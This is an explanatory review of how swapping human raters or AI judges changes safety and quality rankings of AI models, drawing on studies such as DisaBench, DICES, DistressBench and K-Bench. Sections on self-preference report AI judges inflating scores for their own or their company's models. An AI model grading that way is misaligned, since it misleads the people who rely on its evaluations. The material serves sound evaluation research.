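The four raters in *DisaBench* labelled models' answers and also rated each of the 175 prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The most lenient rater gave a median rating of 2, and the harshest gave a median of 4. Yet Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the raters' orderings of the twelve categories of harm, which include stereotyping, pity and dangerous advice.

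Across categories of prompt, these raters appear to differ only in severity. But people who agree about which questions are dangerous can still disagree about the replies, and these raters did. Their agreement on whether an answer was harmful, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. Kim and colleagues also write that each rater gave the highest ratings to the categories closest to their own experience of disability. That is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.99, because raters with different disabilities should then have rated different categories highest.

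The evidence about models is weaker. Llama ranked as the most harmful, followed by Grok and Phi, both before and after a fifth person settled the disputes. But the fifth person judged only the 143 disputed outputs, so the other 382 labels, almost three-quarters of the total, are the same in both rankings. Two unrelated rankings of three models would also match one time in six by chance.

The gaps between neighbouring models are also small for a test of this size. The final labels count 56 of Llama's 175 answers as harmful, 40 of Grok's and 28 of Phi's. Llama and Grok differ by 9 percentage points, and Grok and Phi by 7. If we treat the three sets of answers as independent, the standard errors of these gaps are nearly 5 points and about 4 points. Another set of prompts could therefore reverse the order of either pair, even with the same raters. Only the difference between Llama and Phi is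 clear. Kim and colleagues call the model rankings illustrative.

Some evidence also suggests that a different panel would make different kinds of mistakes. The fifth person was an expert in red teaming (deliberately provoking a model into bad behaviour) but had no personal experience of disability. According to Kim and colleagues, this person flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose experience matched the harm. The original raters also agreed least on subtle categories, with a kappa of 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters). If one model's harmful responses mostly express pity and another's mostly give dangerous advice, a panel that overlooks pity will rate the first model too favourably.

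All three authors work for Microsoft and served as raters, and Microsoft's model, Phi-4, came out safest. Hiding the models' names prevented open favouritism, but it wouldn't prevent bias if the raters and the people who trained Phi-4 shared ideas about what a good answer looks like.

### Crowds and experts

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had a much larger panel of 123 people in the US rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most studies.

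A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. On 30% only the expert label was "unsafe", and on 4% only the crowd's was, so the experts' unsafe rate was 26 percentage points higher. The voting rule may explain part of this gap, because a conversation that 45% of the crowd found unsafe still counts as safe.

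Within the crowd, white men were also more likely to rate conversations safe, while Latino and multiracial raters called more of them unsafe, according to earlier work that Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) summarise in *Annotation alignment*. Such differences can change rankings only if they vary from one conversation to another, and *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that the effects of race, gender and age depend on how harmful the conversation is, as well as on one another. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fits a model to each rater's labels to infer the rater's rules, and reports that groups prioritise different kinds of harm. Groups could therefore disagree about which of two chatbots with different faults is safer.

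Race and gender explain little of some of the differences between individual raters. Movva and colleagues correlated each rater's ratings with GPT-4's. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.107 across all raters and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups of the same race and gender. The ratings from a panel balanced by race and gender can therefore still depend a good deal on which individuals are in it.

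DICES can't be used to compare models, because every conversation in it is with the same chatbot, Google's LaMDA. It shows that experts and the crowd would give LaMDA very different scores, but not whether they would agree that LaMDA is safer than another chatbot. A second DICES set, of 990 conversations rated by people in India and the US, allows a comparison between two national panels but has the same limit.

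In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate how high a group's scores are from whether those scores rise with the severity of harm. In their main dataset, a crowd scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and trained raters marked the same images safe or unsafe using detailed guidelines. Mishra and colleagues divided the crowd by combination of ethnicity, age and gender, such as Latino men of Generation Z.

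Their first measure is the chance that the group gave a higher score to a randomly chosen image that the trained raters called unsafe than to a randomly chosen image that they called safe. If the group added a point to all its scores, the result would stay the same, as long as the scale had room for the higher scores.

The second measure checks whether each step up the scale corresponds to greater severity, as the guidelines define it. Suppose a group scores some images 1, some 2 and some 3, and the trained raters call 20%, 40% and 60% of them unsafe, respectively. Each extra point then indicates a more serious image. If the share were about 40% at all three scores, the group's middle scores would not indicate severity.

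The Latino and East Asian groups did about as well as the others on the first measure but worst on the second. Among East Asian raters, the share of unsafe images didn't rise consistently as scores rose from 1 to 3. Both groups could tell safe images from unsafe ones, but the trained raters' guidelines didn't predict how these groups would grade the cases in between. As the steady and erratic models showed, a panel that spaces the middle grades differently can reverse the ranking of two models even if it treats both alike.

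A low result on these measures doesn't mean a group is bad at judging harm, because the result depends on what the group is compared with. When Mishra and colleagues used the rest of the crowd as the standard instead of the trained raters, the Black groups came last on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd as a whole may miss harms that a historically marginalised group perceives, and that the guidelines may cover those harms better. In a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments, raters to whom religion was important did worse on the second measure than other raters.

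The second measure also depends partly on how harsh a rater is. A rater who separates safe from unsafe images perfectly, with the dividing line near the middle of the scale, scores the maximum of 1. An equally consistent but very harsh rater, who gives every safe image 0 and spreads the unsafe ones over 1 to 4, scores only 0.67. Some of the differences between groups could therefore reflect where on the scale they divide safe from unsafe. Mishra and colleagues don't compare the systems that made the images, so their results show how a ranking could change without showing that one did.

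### Students, experts and AI judges

*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. Both students and experts judged the answers of three small models from 2023. Seventeen pairs of students on a graduate course each put 60 prompts to Mistral 7B, MPT 7B and StableLM 7B. They gave harmless answers a 0 and ranked the harmful ones, with higher numbers for worse answers. Each pair judged all three models (a crossed design), but the students ran the models themselves, so they could have known which model wrote which answer.

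After cleaning, 984 prompts remained. The students judged 61% of MPT's answers harmful, 58% of Mistral's and 49% of StableLM's. StableLM's rate is lower by much more than chance would explain, but the difference between MPT and Mistral is too small to show which is safer.

Two of the study's authors, acting as experts, and three larger AI models then judged the answers to 85 of the prompts, five from each pair of students. The table shows how similarly each pair of judges ranked the answers to a prompt. It uses rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and allows for unranked answers.

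| | Agreement with experts | Agreement with students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.66 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The experts agreed more with the students than with any AI judge, but the students agreed about equally with Claude and the experts. The AI judges agreed with one another (0.68 to 0.78) more than with either group of people. The AI judges were also more lenient. Over the full set of prompts, the smallest gap between an AI judge and the students was on MPT, where Claude rated 56% of answers harmful and the students rated 61% harmful.

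These figures don't show whether the experts would have ranked the models in the same order as the students did. Rank-biased overlap compares the order of three answers to one prompt, not the models' overall results, and Atil and colleagues don't rank the models by the experts' labels alone. Such a ranking would have been uncertain anyway, because with 85 prompts the 9-point gap between Mistral and StableLM has a standard error of about 8 points.

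Movva and colleagues examined which conversations people and an AI judge rated differently, which is better evidence of the risk to rankings. GPT-4 rated 27 DICES conversations safe that most of the crowd rated unsafe. In 17 of these, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot had given a harmless-looking reply. GPT-4 rated another 21 conversations unsafe that most of the crowd rated safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot had said something biased or had failed to object when the user said something biased. A chatbot that gives advice freely would therefore get worse safety ratings from this crowd, and one that stays neutral about prejudice would get worse ratings from GPT-4.

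### Disagreement that varies by model

A biased panel is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if its error is the same for both. But two studies from Appen, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, suggest that some models' answers are harder to grade than others'.

The first study, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), tested four models on 726 prompts, half of which included an image. Seventeen people, who didn't know which model wrote each answer, rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). Each answer received about 16 ratings. Pixtral 12B was rated above 1 in 62% of cases, Qwen VL Plus in 39%, GPT-4o in 19% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 11%. These gaps are so wide that only a panel with very different views could change the order.

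For the second study, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same prompts to a newer model from each company and had 12 new raters rate the responses. The table combines the study's rating counts with its measures of agreement. Gwet's AC2 measures agreement and is designed for cases where most ratings are the same.

| Model | Panel | Rated 2 or more | Rated 3 or more | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2 |
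|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | First | 11% | 6% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | First | 19% | 15% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen VL Plus | First | 39% | 31% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Pixtral 12B | First | 62% | 53% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Second | 19% | 8% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | Second | 27% | 13% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Qwen Omni | Second | 34% | 27% | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
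| Pixtral Large | Second | 55% | 43% | 46% | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Raters seem to disagree most about the Claude models and GPT-5 when agreement is measured with alpha, but they agree almost perfectly about these models when it is measured with AC2. The results differ because alpha compares the amount of disagreement with how much the ratings vary overall. Nearly all of Claude's answers got the lowest rating, so even a few small disagreements look large by comparison. A low alpha for a very safe model is therefore poor evidence that people disagree about how safe it is.

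The content of the disagreements matters more. Van Doren and Ford found that over half of the disagreements about Claude Sonnet 3.5 were between "refused to answer" and "answered harmlessly". Both count as a 1 on the harm scale, so these disagreements can't change Claude's safety score. They seem to lower its exact agreement in the table, which appears to count refusals as a separate rating. The first study reported an alpha of 0.53 for Claude instead of 0.28, perhaps because it treated refusals differently. More than a fifth of the disagreements about Pixtral 12B were over how severe a serious harm was, at the top of the scale. Ford and colleagues also found that ratings of the two Pixtral models tended to be further apart.

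A new panel could thus change Pixtral's average rating a good deal while barely changing Claude's. This doesn't prove that the panel's error differs between models, because raters can disagree and still be right on average, or agree and all be wrong. But it makes it less plausible that the error is the same for both. The order would probably stay the same, since Pixtral is so far behind that even a lenient panel would be unlikely to rate it safer than Claude.

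The order of GPT-4o and GPT-5 is much less certain. Ford and colleagues count any rating above 1 as a successful attack, and by that measure GPT-5 is less safe, with attacks succeeding 27% of the time against 19% for GPT-4o. If only ratings of 3 or more count, GPT-5 is safer, at 13% against 15%. The order changes because of answers rated "mildly harmful", which made up 14% of GPT-5's ratings and 4% of GPT-4o's. A panel that rated those answers harmless would reverse the order.

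No one rated both GPT-4o and GPT-5, so GPT-5's extra "mild" ratings could come from the model or from the new panel. The refusals suggest that the model explains at least some of them, because raters have more to object to when a model answers. The first panel marked 63% of its ratings of GPT-4o as refusals, while the second marked only 0.4% of its ratings of GPT-5 that way. The second panel was willing to use the refusal label, which it applied to 40% of its ratings of Qwen Omni.

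Ford and colleagues' statistical model allows for harsh and lenient individual raters, but changing panels still made comparisons less precise. The standard errors are 0.06 or 0.07 for comparisons between GPT-4o and the other older models, and almost four times as large, at 0.23 or 0.24, for comparisons with the newer models.

### Other panels

Several more safety studies used varied or expert raters, but none of them had two panels rank the same models. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) had people in India, Korea and Singapore rate material in several languages. Korea had two pools of raters, but one worked on the English prompts and the other on the Korean versions, so a difference between the pools could come from the language instead of the people. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected 15,000 ratings from 100 people, but they rated how harmful 150 prompts were, not models' answers.

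*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on risks to children. A clinical psychologist graded answers about mental illness and emotional dependency, and 30 parents graded most of the rest, so the psychologist and the parents graded different answers. A second parent repeated the first parent's work on a small sample, and the two agreed on 78% of the labels. When choosing the better of two answers, they picked opposite winners in 17.5% of 120 comparisons, and in another 11.7% only one parent called a tie. Parents can therefore disagree about which answer is better, but the study's failure rates, from 2% to 58%, come from AI judges and so don't show how different parents would rank the models.

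Experts sometimes agree much more closely. For *FUSE* (2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 harmful answers and 50 records of how models had defended against misuse. The reliability of a single expert's score was 0.85 for the answers and 0.91 for the records, when differences in strictness between experts count as error. One expert was still consistently stricter, and never used the top of the scale on the harmful answers. The gap between the study's AI judge and the experts varied with the severity of the case, so *FUSE* relies on comparisons between models rather than absolute scores.

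In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labelled 198 outputs from eight AI agents that operate phones, and they agreed on 85% of the 40 borderline cases. The study compares two people rather than two panels, and about 25 outputs per agent is too few to rank the eight agents reliably.

The closest thing to the missing test is *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), which looked at general preferences rather than safety. It compared how a crowd and a pool of experts ranked six models on two datasets. The two pools often disagreed about single items, but they ranked the models in the same order on each dataset. Six models can be ordered in 720 ways, so this is much stronger evidence than agreement on the order of three models.

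Jha warns against expecting the same result with more models. Changing the pool typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points. If two models' rates each move independently by that much, the gap between them typically moves by 1.9 × √2, or about 2.7 points. One pair of neighbours in the ranking was 0.8 points apart, so it had a 38% chance of swapping. A ranking with more models has more pairs of neighbours, and the gaps between them tend to be smaller. Jha estimates that a change of pool has a 0.86 probability of moving at least one model in a ranking of ten, and is almost certain to do so in a ranking of twenty.

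The same calculation would work for safety. Large gaps, like the one between Pixtral and Claude, would probably remain with a new panel, but small ones, like the one between Mistral and MPT, might not. Estimating either probability would require knowing how far a change of panel typically moves a model's safety score relative to other models' scores, which none of these safety studies measured.

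## What happens to scores and ranks when AI judges are swapped?

Several experiments with AI judges have measured directly how a new panel changes each model's score and rank. Researchers can store every answer and have a second set of AI judges grade them all under the same instructions, so only the judges change. AI grading is also cheap, and Brueckner and colleagues paid $997 for the 4,806 assessments in *K-Bench*, about 21 cents each, even though the judges had to open and inspect files.

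### Replacing a whole panel

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how 25 models reply to people in a suicidal or self-harm crisis. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages for 718 conversations. For each conversation, they also settled on a weighted checklist of what a good reply should do, such as naming a crisis line. Three AI judges mark each item as met or not met, and the majority decides. A model's score, from 0 to 1, is the average share of the total weight that its replies earn.

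The regular judges were Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rein and colleagues then had Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2512 and GPT-5.6 Luna grade the same 17,950 replies. The new panel's scores were 0.045 lower on average, and the median model's score fell from 0.714 to 0.666. But the two panels ranked only 4 of the 300 pairs of models in a different order (Kendall's tau = 0.973). No model moved more than two places, and the top five kept their order.

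Rein and colleagues had compared all 455 possible three-judge panels from 15 candidates with clinicians' labels on a sample of replies. The replacement panel ranked only 308th, but it agreed with the clinicians almost as well as the regular panel did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.718 compared with 0.732.

The gaps between models' scores were less stable than the models' ranking. On checklist items about disclaimers, such as a reminder that the chatbot is not a clinician, the best model led the median by 0.773 with the first panel and by 0.587 with the second. On items about calming the person down, the lead hardly changed, from 0.287 to 0.273.

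Replacing the judges changed the ranking less than running the models again. Each model went through all the conversations three times, and even with the same judges, some models moved three places between runs. Only 11 of the 24 gaps between neighbouring models were large enough to rule out the choice of conversations as the cause. The high tau therefore means that the two panels rank the models almost identically on this set of replies, but many neighbouring models could still swap places on new conversations.

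The checklist probably explains much of the stability, because both panels used the same list and items such as whether a reply names a crisis line leave a judge little to interpret. The clinicians who labelled the sample also agreed most on items of this kind. They gave the same verdict 93% of the time on disclaimers, but 75% on whether a reply had recognised the person's distress. Voorhees's rankings of search systems were likewise less stable when each assessor decided what a good answer should contain.

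### When the shift differs from model to model

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, swapped a single judge rather than a panel. They tested whether seven models follow rules taken from published documents, including financial regulations and the specifications OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their own models. A judge labels each response compliant, marginal or in violation, and a model's score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance. The primary judge was Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3.7 Flash then regraded 1,732 of the stored responses, and GPT-5.4 regraded 940.

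The table shows how much each model's score changed when the new judge replaced the primary one.

| Model | Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.020 | −0.053 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.045 | −0.090 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.024 | −0.084 |
| GPT-4o | +0.090 | −0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.058 | −0.104 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.109 | −0.107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.087 | −0.154 |
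| Average | +0.037 | −0.098 |

Gemma's highest and lowest scores from the three judges differed by 0.216, but the two new judges ranked all seven models identically. Their order differed from the primary judge's for only one of the 21 pairs of models (Kendall's tau = 0.905), and the two models in that pair were 0.02 apart.

The Gemini judge raised the scores of six models and lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, changing the difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma by 0.196. This is rater-by-model interaction, because a difference in severity alone would have moved every score in a column by the same amount. The interaction was large enough to reverse the order of models with quite different scores. But the order held for all but one pair, because in the others the interaction either widened the gap or was too small to close it.

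The judges also disagreed more about some models than others. A new judge gave the same verdict as the primary one on about 84% of the Claude models' responses, but on only 64% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Rhodes and Singer suggest that weaker models produce more borderline responses. If so, error varies across models, and we can't rely on Vossler and colleagues' guarantee that a biased judge preserves the models' order, which requires constant error.

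Rhodes and Singer trusted a measure only if it moved by less than 0.05 when the judge changed. The models' scores mostly failed this test, so Rhodes and Singer advise users to rely on the ranking and to quote any score with its range across judges. On 40 prompts that tested strict rules in OpenAI's specification, for example, GPT-4o broke the rules 35% of the time according to the primary judge, 22.5% according to the Gemini judge and 42.5% according to the GPT judge.

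### Judges who disagree about a pass mark

A range of this size can decide whether any model passes. In *K-Bench*, either two models or none reached the 8-point mark, depending on the judge. The average score across all nine models was 5.37 with GPT-5.6-sol as the judge, 6.24 with Grok 4.5 and 6.38 with Qwen3.8-max. The share of work rated as fully satisfying the user ranged from 22% with the strictest judge to 49% with the most lenient.

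The majority verdict mostly reflects the standard of the two more lenient judges, rather than a neutral level between all three. On 335 pieces of work, two judges were satisfied and one was not, and GPT-5.6-sol was the lone objector on 311 of them. No person graded any of the work, so nobody knows which judge's score of 8 is closest to what a scientist would accept.

### A medical test with human raters

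*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), a much smaller study that also used human raters, found a less stable ranking. Afrasyab took 50 health conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message in each, and had four models reply. A reply counted as safe if it recognised that something was missing, expressed uncertainty or asked a question, and as unsafe if it gave a confident answer anyway. The same four models then judged all 200 replies. The table gives the percentage of each model's replies that each judge accepted as safe.

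| Model that replied | GPT-5.5 as judge | Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86 | 78 | 67 | 64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84 | 78 | 74 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 72 | 56 | 72 |

All four judges put Opus first but disagreed about the rest. Afrasyab originally used GPT-5.5 as the only judge, which put GPT-5.5 second, one reply ahead of Grok. Afrasyab then scored each model using only the three judges from other companies. GPT-5.5's rate of unsafe replies rose from 14% to 30%, and it dropped to third, behind Grok at 21%. Afrasyab writes in the abstract that the effect is large enough to change which model appears to over-commit least, but in the study's own figures Opus has the lowest rate by both methods, at 6% and 8%.

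Scoring each model without its own company's judge also gives each model a different trio of judges, which Afrasyab acknowledges makes the design partly nested. GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge, and only its own score lost the benefit of that leniency. Using the same judges for every model is fairer, and GPT-5.5 is still third with all four judges or with any one of them dropped for every model. GPT-5.5's original second place thus came from using it as the sole judge. Even so, it trails Grok on the full panel by less than 4 percentage points, or about two replies out of 50.

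To compare the AI judges with people, Afrasyab sampled 50 replies. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, labelled them without seeing which model had written each reply or how the AI judges had labelled it. The AI judges accepted between 66% and 84% of the sample. One clinician accepted 52%, Afrasyab 54% and the other clinician 70%.

All four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician by more than chance would explain, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The two clinicians were 18 points apart, the same gap as between the strictest and most lenient AI judges. Afrasyab's labels matched the stricter clinician's on 47 of the 50 replies, so a majority vote of Afrasyab and the two clinicians depends heavily on Afrasyab's own view. Afrasyab therefore treats the two independent clinicians as the main reference.

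Some of the test cases were unsuitable. The 50 replies came from 33 shortened messages, and Afrasyab found that 14 of these could still be answered as they stood. Seven were requests for rewriting or administrative help, where caution isn't the right response. The judges looked even more lenient without such cases. On the 28 replies to clinical questions that really did lack information, their average acceptance rate was 29 percentage points above the human majority's, compared with 21 points on the full sample.

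The sample contained only 12 or 13 replies per model, far too few to determine the order of the four models from the clinicians' labels. It provides some evidence that AI judges set a lower bar than clinicians, but very little evidence on whether clinicians would rank the models differently.

### Judges that favour their own answers

GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own replies, but that figure mixes three things: how good the replies were, how lenient GPT-5.5 is as a judge, and any special generosity towards itself. Only the last is rater-by-model interaction. To isolate it, one subtracts the other two:

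$$\text{interaction} = \text{score given} - \text{model's average} - \text{judge's average} + \text{overall average}$$

Across the four judges, GPT-5.5's replies averaged 74%. As a judge, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of all replies, 6 points more than the overall average of 78%. Its leniency alone would therefore have raised the score it gave its own replies to about 80%. The actual score was about 86%, and the remaining 6 points are interaction. Afrasyab leaves self-ratings out of the averages, which gives an interaction of 11 points.

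With 50 replies per model, the result for GPT-5.5 alone could be due to chance. Across all four judges, Afrasyab finds a self-preference (p = 0.04). The test compares the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04.

In *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026), eleven models answered questions about images in 158,400 conversations, and each model then graded every conversation against a reference answer. Judges' leniency varied as much as models' ability. The strictest judge accepted 40.4% of answers and the most lenient 72.0%, while acceptance rates averaged 33.4% for the worst model's answers and 62.9% for the best model's. If each model graded only its own answers, a mediocre model that judged leniently could outscore a better one that judged strictly.

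After removing leniency and ability with the formula above, Teja and colleagues found that all eleven models favoured their own answers. The average advantage was 2.6 percentage points, and the largest was 12.9 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model in the study. Self-grading would therefore have made the weakest model look closer to the others than it was. Averaging over all eleven judges would reduce that 12.9-point bias to little more than one point, because only one judge has it.

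A panel of three gives less protection against a judge that overrates its own work. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok 4.5 were both judges and contestants. GPT-5.6-sol scored its own work 2.84 points above its average for the other models, while the other two judges put the difference at 2.01. The excess of 0.83 points is about twice the 0.42-point gap between first and second place in the combined ranking. Grok's excess was only 0.11 points.

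In the averages Brueckner and colleagues give for each judge, Qwen3.8-max and Grok rank all nine models identically. GPT-5.6-sol reverses three of the 36 pairs in that ranking, each time in favour of an OpenAI model. It places itself above claude-opus-5, and places gpt-5.6-luna, another OpenAI model, above both claude-opus-5 and kimi-k3. Brueckner and colleagues can't tell whether the judge recognises its own family's style or applies different standards for good work. Either way, they trust the ranking from judges with no model in the contest more than the combined ranking.

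Rein and colleagues found no important effect of this kind in *DistressBench*, even though the leading model came from Meta and Meta's Llama was the most lenient judge. Their detailed checklist may have limited favouritism. But a clear standard doesn't always prevent it, since the judges in Teja and colleagues' study favoured themselves even when they had a reference answer to compare with.

Rein and colleagues' check also shows that trying to remove favouritism can disturb a ranking. For each of the eleven models whose company had a judge on the panel, they removed that judge. With two judges left, an item counts as met only if both agree, so scores fall even without favouritism. Among models with no connection to the panel, removing Llama lowered scores by 0.076 on average, and removing Gemini lowered them by 0.023. Because some models lost a lenient judge, some a strict one and some none,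 ranks moved by up to five places. Replacing all three judges for every model had moved ranks by no more than two places.

### What carries over to human panels

The same arithmetic applies to human raters. They seldom grade their own answers, but a company's staff may grade its model, as Microsoft's staff did in *DisaBench*. A model trained on ratings from one pool of raters may also score higher with that pool than with another. Removing a suspect rater from only some models' panels would cause the same problem it caused in *DistressBench*.

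Close agreement between AI panels is much weaker evidence about how people would rate the models, because AI judges may share errors. The two *DistressBench* panels had no judge in common, but each included a Gemini model, and both used the same instructions. In Afrasyab's sample, all four judges accepted 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected eight of those and the other rejected five. If shared mistakes like these fall mostly on one model, the judges can agree on an order that people would reject. In Fiedler's test with biology questions, two AI judges reversed people's order for the same pair of models.

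Adding judges helps only if their mistakes differ. In Teja and colleagues' study, the majority vote of eleven judges matched human verdicts on 96.0% of 400 conversations, while the best single judge matched 92.5%. In Afrasyab's study, a four-judge panel that accepted a reply when at least two judges did had a kappa of 0.30 with the stricter clinician, while Grok alone reached 0.55. The first task had reference answers, and the judges differed enough in leniency that their errors could offset one another. In the second, the judges were more lenient than that clinician in nearly all their disagreements, so a vote couldn't cancel them. The second study had only 50 replies, so the difference between 0.30 and 0.55 is uncertain.

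Rein and colleagues ran the most extensive check against clinicians. Three clinicians labelled 2,908 checklist items, and the AI panel's average kappa with each clinician was 0.732, higher than the clinicians' 0.640 with one another. This is encouraging, although the panel's verdict is a majority of three judges, which is naturally steadier than one person's judgment. The labels cover replies from only four models, so they can't confirm the ranking of all 25.

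Changing a human panel usually alters more than these experiments did. New raters may notice different things, as the crowd workers in the translation study did, or read the instructions differently. They can also rarely grade every output, so chance affects the results more.

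## How should raters be assigned, and how many are needed?

Raters can seldom grade every output, so someone has to decide who grades what. Suppose a company wants to compare four models' answers to 500 prompts, 2,000 answers in all, and can pay ten people to rate 200 each. It could assign the answers at random, or it could give each rater 50 prompts and have them rate all four models' answers to each one. Both plans cost the same, but the second compares the models more reliably.

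### Who rates which outputs

The main evidence comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 15 German and 13 Chinese versions of each of 181 documents. The raters were professional translators, seven for German and six for Chinese, and three of them rated every version of a given document. Riley and colleagues could then simulate many smaller studies by choosing which of the three ratings to use.

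They judged each way of assigning raters by its stable ranking probability, which is how often the second of two simulated studies with the same design agrees with the first. The second study agrees if every pair of systems that differs significantly in the first is in the same order in the second, whether or not the difference is significant there too. For example, if the first study finds both A and B significantly better than C but no significant difference between A and B, the second agrees if it ranks them A, B, C or B, A, C, but not if it ranks them A, C, B.

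The measure has a weakness, because a first study that finds no significant differences counts as agreeing with any second study. But Riley and colleagues also tried about a dozen other measures, including Kendall's tau, and the same designs did best on all of them.

Riley and colleagues compared three ways of assigning the work:

1. Any rater can receive any translation.
2. Each rater receives equal numbers of translations from every system, possibly of different documents.
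3. One rater judges every system's version of a document.

Having one rater judge every system's version of an item gave the most stable rankings. For German, it roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving each rater equal numbers of items from every system also helped a lot, but generally less. It stops a harsh rater from hurting one system more than another, but it doesn't help if a rater is harsh only about certain items, such as sports reports. If that rater judges every version of a sports report, the harshness affects all the systems equally. The same reasoning applies to a safety rater who objects to any answer about drugs.

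Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, reject this plan as impractical because raters would tire of reading the same sentence over and over. However, the professionals in Riley and colleagues' study managed up to 15 versions. Four chatbots' answers to one question should be less tedious to read, since they usually differ more than translations do, but comparing twenty models could still tire raters.

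Sharing the work equally among raters made the German rankings more stable, but the Chinese rankings were more stable when a few people did most of the work. Riley and colleagues attribute this difference to how the raters disagreed. Pairs of Chinese raters ranked the systems similarly over all the documents they shared (an average tau of 0.85) but not on single documents (0.29). For German, the figures were 0.69 and 0.40. If raters agree overall but react differently to single documents, averaging one person's ratings over many documents gives a more stable result than combining several people's ratings of different documents.

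Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, together with training and clear guidelines. Another reason for equal shares is that if one person does most of the rating, the ranking mostly reflects that person's preferences, however repeatable it is. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a more stable ranking could be further from the true one.

### Adjusting for harsh raters afterwards

When raters have judged different outputs, evaluators often try to remove differences in severity by normalising the scores. The usual method converts each rating to a z-score, which measures how far it is from that rater's own average:

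$$z = \frac{\text{rating} - \text{rater's mean}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

If a harsh rater averages 40 points with a standard deviation of 10, a rating of 50 becomes a z-score of +1. If a lenient rater averages 70 with a standard deviation of 15, a rating of 85 becomes the same z-score.

This assumes that both raters saw outputs of similar quality. If they didn't, normalisation removes real differences between the outputs. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) gives an example with batches of four translations. A rating of 50 has a z-score of 0 in a batch rated 25, 50, 50 and 75. Its z-score rises to +0.39 if the batch includes a terrible translation (0, 25, 50 and 75) and falls to −0.39 if it includes an excellent one (25, 50, 75 and 100). In the extreme case, a nested design where one person rates only model A and another rates only model B, both models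 average exactly zero after normalisation, however different they are.

Knowles looked for this problem in the WMT translation competitions of 2018 to 2020. If normalisation removed only differences between raters, deleting one system from the data wouldn't change the order of the others. Deleting the lowest-ranked system reordered the others in 4 of 21 rankings where nearly every batch of work included all the systems, and in 18 of 25 where raters judged sentences within whole documents and so saw only some of the systems. Many of these changes were swaps between close neighbours. But VolcTrans, which WMT ranked first for Chinese to English in 2020, began to fall in the ranking when Knowles artificially lowered the scores of the human translations. Its win may have depended partly on which other translations its raters saw.

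Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly. Z-scores helped most when items were poorly assigned to raters, and helped less when the same rater judged every version of an item and the work was split equally among raters. Z-scoring also sets each rater's average to zero, which removes the absolute level of the scores, so the results can't show whether a model meets a release threshold.

A safer basis for normalisation is a calibration set, a small set of outputs that every rater judges. Any difference between raters' averages on that set comes from the raters, because the outputs are the same. WMT tried this in 2022 with about 100 sentences per language pair. Knowles and Lo show that the set's share of a rater's work depends on how much else the rater does. It was less than 3% for a typical English-to-Chinese rater but about 11% for a typical English-to-Japanese rater.

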